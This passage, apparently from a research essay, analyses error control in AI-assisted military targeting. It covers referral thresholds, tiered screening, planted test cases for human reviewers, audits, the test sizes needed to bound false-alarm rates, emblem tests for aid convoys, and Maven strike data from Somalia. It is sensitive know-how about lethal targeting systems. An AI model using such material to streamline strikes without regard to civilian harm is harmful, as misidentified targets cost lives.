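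A middle zone based on the score catches only cases that the software scores as doubtful. A novel object can receive a very high score, so detecting such objects requires a separate filter that measures how far an image lies from the training images. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter can be added to an existing detector and shows why the system declined to classify something. The filter would also use some of the 120 checks, probably many of them in the first weeks in a new area.

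The best lower threshold also changes during the day. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, modeled a language model that can pass questions to human experts with a waiting list. As the list grows, each referral delays the others, so the system should refer only the more doubtful answers. When the list is full, it can't refer anything, and the language model's answer goes out unchecked. In targeting, however, if the list is full, the decision must wait and nobody may attack the vehicle. The modeled experts never get tired or make mistakes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates reviewers who improve at first and then get worse as their workload builds up, which would justify referring fewer cases late in a shift.

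The best evidence that this division of labor can work comes from medicine. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), software handled the mammograms it was confident about and referred the others to radiologists. On its own, the software was worse than the average radiologist, finding 84.6 percent of cancers compared with 87.2 percent and raising more false alarms. But it was very good when it was confident. The combination found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than radiologists alone and lowered their false-alarm rate by 1 percentage point, while correctly dismissing 63 percent of the exams.

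This was a simulation on past exams, funded by Vara, which employs some of the authors. It counted only cancers that the screening program had found, so it can't show how many dismissed exams contained a cancer that everyone had missed. A force likewise can't tell how many of the 9,880 vehicles it dismisses are real targets.

### Tiered screening

A detector with too many false alarms can still be useful if a second detector checks its alarms first. Cazares, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, shows this by adding a slower, more expensive scanner to the cargo example. The second scanner examines only the 590 items the first one flagged. It flags 88 of the 90 bombs among them and 20 of the 500 harmless items.

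| | Bombs flagged | Harmless items flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First scanner alone | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Second scanner alone, on all cargo | 98 | 400 | 20% |
| First scanner, then second | 88 | 20 | 81% |

The middle row assumes that the second scanner would perform equally well on all cargo. It is better than the first scanner, but most of its alarms would still be false if it were used alone. It does well in the last row because the first scanner has raised the share of bombs in the cargo it checks from 1 percent to 15 percent.

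A second tier can't recover what the first one missed. Together, the two scanners miss 12 of the 100 bombs, 10 of which never reach the second scanner. The first tier should therefore have a low threshold. Its raw alarms should go to another machine wherever possible, because people who hear constant false alarms may turn the alarm off. Cazares cites a newspaper report that before the USS Stark was attacked, someone aboard had turned off an audible alarm because its beeping bothered him, and that the radar operator was looking away when the visual warning appeared.

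The result in the last row assumes, though Cazares does not say so, that the second scanner is no more likely to flag a harmless item that the first scanner flagged than any other harmless item. If 250 of the 500 false alarms come from dense blocks of food that look like explosives to both machines, the second scanner will flag all 250 of them and 10 of the others. Precision is then 25 percent. It does no harm if both scanners recognize the same bombs, because the second then misses fewer of the bombs that the first flagged. Buyers should test a second tier on the first tier's actual false alarms, because a good result on ordinary cargo, or ordinary trucks, is little evidence of how it will do on the items the first tier wrongly flagged.

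### Making sure the review is real

When the second tier is a person, the force also has to make sure that person actually examines each vehicle. There are several ways to do this, but there seems to be no published controlled trial of any of them with targeting staff. The evidence for them comes from laboratories, hospitals and airports.

Reviewers can judge each vehicle before they see the machine's answer. Similarly, in the system Leibig and colleagues designed, radiologists would receive both suspicious and doubtful exams without seeing how the software had classified them. But the study reused decisions that radiologists had made without AI, so it doesn't show whether hiding the answer helps. Judging first is not enough to prevent deference. In the experiment with the robot that agreed or disagreed at random, people had already decided, yet they reversed their decision in most disagreements.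 Recording reviewers' first and final decisions would at least show how often this happens.

Hiding the score also achieves little if reviewers know they see only flagged vehicles. The force could mix in one dismissed vehicle for every flagged one. But the team would then have time to review only 60 flagged vehicles an hour, and about 49 launchers would reach the team instead of 67.

A check against separate data is more promising, because it can reveal errors that even careful review of the original data would miss. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The tool always consults the military's global no-strike list, and users choose which other data to add, how far to search and how many times to repeat the check. The no-strike list can be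 out of date, so Palantir sees value in adding phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid groups. Palantir's engineers demonstrated the tool at a trade show, but the demonstration didn't measure how many mistakes it catches. The tool would have helped with the school in Minab only if someone had included a source that listed the school.

Planted test cases have the strongest experimental support. Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns or bombs into X-rays of real bags and notifies screeners afterward that the threat was not real. U.S. screeners who fall below a monthly standard must take extra training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested whether planted cases also help people find real targets. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, and a T was present in 10 percent of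 the trials. They found more of the real Ts when the researchers added 50 test trials to every 250 real ones, and false alarms stayed very rare.

The benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. When students searched for both a T and an O, planting mostly one letter did little to help them find the other. This seriously limits the method's use in targeting, where a reviewer has to notice many kinds of wrong target. Planted buses would probably not help anyone notice an outdated record. Realism can also be a problem with familiar threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that some projected images look unrealistic, which could make them less effective.

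A few planted cases are enough to make errors noticeably more common. If 1 flag in 31 is wrong, adding 8 false targets to every 100 flags would raise the share of wrong ones to about 10 percent and add 8 percent to the work. Measuring a reviewer's performance takes longer, because planting 50 errors at that rate requires 625 real flags. Even then, a reviewer who catches 25 of the 50 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 36 to 64 percent. An airport screener who misses a projected bomb does no harm, but a planted target in a live system could be attacked, so the software would have to remove it before any order could reach a crew.

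A targeting cell could also change the question it asks reviewers. The probe-trials paper cites an experiment in which people picked the item that most resembled the target, instead of deciding whether a target was present, and rarity no longer affected how often they missed it. The effect returned when a later study added the yes-or-no decision back as a second step. Reviewers could name the weakest target in each batch of 20 and send it for a full recheck. This would delay 5 percent of targets, most of them sound, but nobody could approve a whole batch without comparing its members.

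Minimum review times are the easiest measure to impose and probably the weakest at catching errors. In the experiments on rare targets, making people wait before they answered did not eliminate the problem, because they could wait without looking. A minimum time does limit how many names an officer can review. At ten minutes a name, one officer would need more than 6,000 hours to get through Lavender's list, compared with about 206 at the reported pace.

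### Audits

A force also needs to check decisions afterward, including decisions to dismiss. Saketos and colleagues show why with a system that gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. If early results make the software look better than it is, the system stops referring such cases to experts, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. They address this by assuming the worst about the software until enough reviews have come in, which takes a lot of experts' time at the start.

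An audit of dismissed vehicles should include both a random sample and some vehicles that scored just below the lower threshold. Random sampling alone is inefficient when targets are rare. With the lower threshold at 2.55, a random sample of 120 dismissed vehicles would contain a launcher less than half the time, while the 120 that scored just below the threshold would contain about 13 launchers. But the force already expects to miss those launchers. Only a random sample can reveal a group that the model scores very low, such as launchers under a new kind of net.

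Audits of approved targets are harder because they require finding out who was there. The nearest American equivalent is an annual report to Congress on civilian harm. According to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), the latest one acknowledged the deaths from two attacks in Yemen in 2025. Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, finds that the military has still not accounted for dozens of other victims from that year. A review of alleged harm can't produce an error rate, because mistakes in remote places may go unreported. To estimate one, investigators would have to examine a random sample of all strikes, and the Pentagon has lost many of the people who could do it. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the civilian-protection program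 the Pentagon ended in 2025 also called for mapping where civilians were before an attack.

### How many trucks a test needs

Before deployment, developers can test the detector on vehicles whose identity they know. If the true false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms among *n* independent non-targets is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *f* gives approximately

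upper bound = 3/*n*.

A detector with a higher rate than this would have less than a 5 percent chance of a perfect score.

| Non-targets tested, no false alarms | Upper bound on false-alarm rate | False alarms this allows among 9,900 vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 297 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 41,000 | 0.007% | 0.7 |

At the strict threshold of 3.80, the search system should have a false-alarm rate of about 7 in 100,000. To show this, a developer needs to run the system on about 41,000 non-targets and get no false alarms. A system that only just meets the standard would nearly always fail this test, because it would raise 3 false alarms on average. If the developer allows one false alarm, the test needs about 66,000 non-targets.

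The vehicles must also be independent of one another. If the 41,000 images show 410 trucks from 100 angles each, and the detector gives the same result for every view of a truck, the test provides only as much evidence as 410 independent vehicles. The upper bound on the false-alarm rate is then 0.7 percent, or 72 false alarms per search.

Some systems don't have a countable set of non-targets. Cazares points out that a detector scanning a road for buried bombs examines a continuous stream of data, so nobody can count how many times it correctly found nothing. Testers then have to report false alarms per kilometer or per hour. By the same arithmetic, a drone that scans 1,000 square kilometers of open country without a false alarm could still average 3 false alarms per 1,000 square kilometers.

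Testing the machine and the reviewers together allows a smaller test of the machine, but showing how well the reviewers perform may itself take a large test. If reviewers catch 90 percent of the machine's false alarms, the machine's own false-alarm rate can be ten times higher, and a test with 4,100 non-targets is enough. To demonstrate the 90 percent by the same rule, reviewers would have to catch 30 machine errors out of 30. A machine that makes 7 errors in 10,000 would have to examine about 42,000 non-targets to produce 30 errors. Testers could construct false targets instead, but the result would then depend on how closely those resemble the machine's real mistakes.

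### Who is missing from the test set

A low overall false-alarm rate can hide a high rate for a small group. If a test set of 41,000 vehicles includes 20 aid trucks and the system flags none of them, its false-alarm rate for aid trucks could still be 14 percent. If the set includes no aid trucks, the test can't measure that rate at all.

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that this gap exists in practice. The Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognize aid workers, and the red cross, the red crescent and the logos of aid groups appear to be absent from training sets or treated as background. Outsiders cannot easily confirm what the training sets contain, but the concern is reasonable because aid groups, like armies, often travel in convoys of armored vehicles, store goods in guarded compounds and communicate heavily by radio. In April 2024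 Israeli forces struck a visibly marked World Central Kitchen convoy in Gaza, although there is no public evidence that software selected it.

The article proposes pass-or-fail tests in which the system must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. About 300 independent examples without a failure would show that the failure rate is below 1 percent. The article also proposes that commanders certify before deployment that someone has tested the system against the aid groups and civilian conditions in the area. If an enemy illegally painted a red cross on a launcher, a system that passed the emblem test would not recommend striking it, but a person could still examine the vehicle and decide. The test would not protect the many civilians who carry no emblem.

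### Fewer errors per strike, more strikes

Even a well-tested system can increase the number of wrongful attacks if the force using it makes more strikes. If a force makes 1,000 strikes and 4 percent hit the wrong target, that is 40 wrongful attacks. If new software halves the error rate to 2 percent and the force makes 4,000 strikes, there are 80. A commander could answer that the force also hit 3,920 correct targets instead of 960, which might shorten the war. That could be a good argument, but it depends on whether the extra strikes were worth the harm they caused, and the lower error rate does not show that they were.

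The case that AI could reduce misidentification is still serious. If misidentification caused half the civilian harm in Afghanistan, as Crootof reports, a tool that halved those mistakes would reduce harm per strike by a quarter, though total harm would return to its old level if the number of strikes rose by a third. Software can read far more photographs, videos and aid groups' reports than analysts can in the time available. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help militaries improve their record. She also sees a tension between its speed and the need to study who is near a target.

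How much of the benefit a force keeps depends on how it uses the time saved. David Deptula, a retired general, told the magazine that in 2015 it could take planners more than 45 days to get a target in Syria approved. Better checks could shorten that without lowering the standard. But he doesn't expect these tools to apply in a war with China, where there might be tens of thousands of targets a day and many would be far from civilians.

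### Maven in Somalia

The Airwars counts for Somalia are the only public before-and-after figures for Maven. Bot Mutiny's summary of the counts shows that strikes rose from 64 to 153 after Maven arrived, and minimum civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that a joint analysis by Airwars and The Intercept, published in November 2026, found no evidence that the software had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

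Most of that increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for about 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the first period had only 64 strikes, so that difference could be due to chance.

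The figures also cannot show what Maven contributed. The Trump administration designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, loosened the "near certainty" rules that had applied to strikes there, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also came to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

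Maven's early software may have been inaccurate. Katrina Manson's book reports that in unfamiliar terrain the first models correctly detected less than 30 percent of objects, and sometimes less than 10 percent. But Maven's developers had first trained the software on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, so those figures may not apply there. When asked about the findings, Palantir said that its technology was critical to protecting civilians but gave no error rates.

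The Intercept considers it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from enough cases without knowing which strikes used it. Just Security calls on Congress to make the Pentagon disclose when an algorithm contributed to civilian harm. That would help investigators explain individual mistakes, but to compare error rates they would also need to know which of the other strikes used AI, and under what rules.
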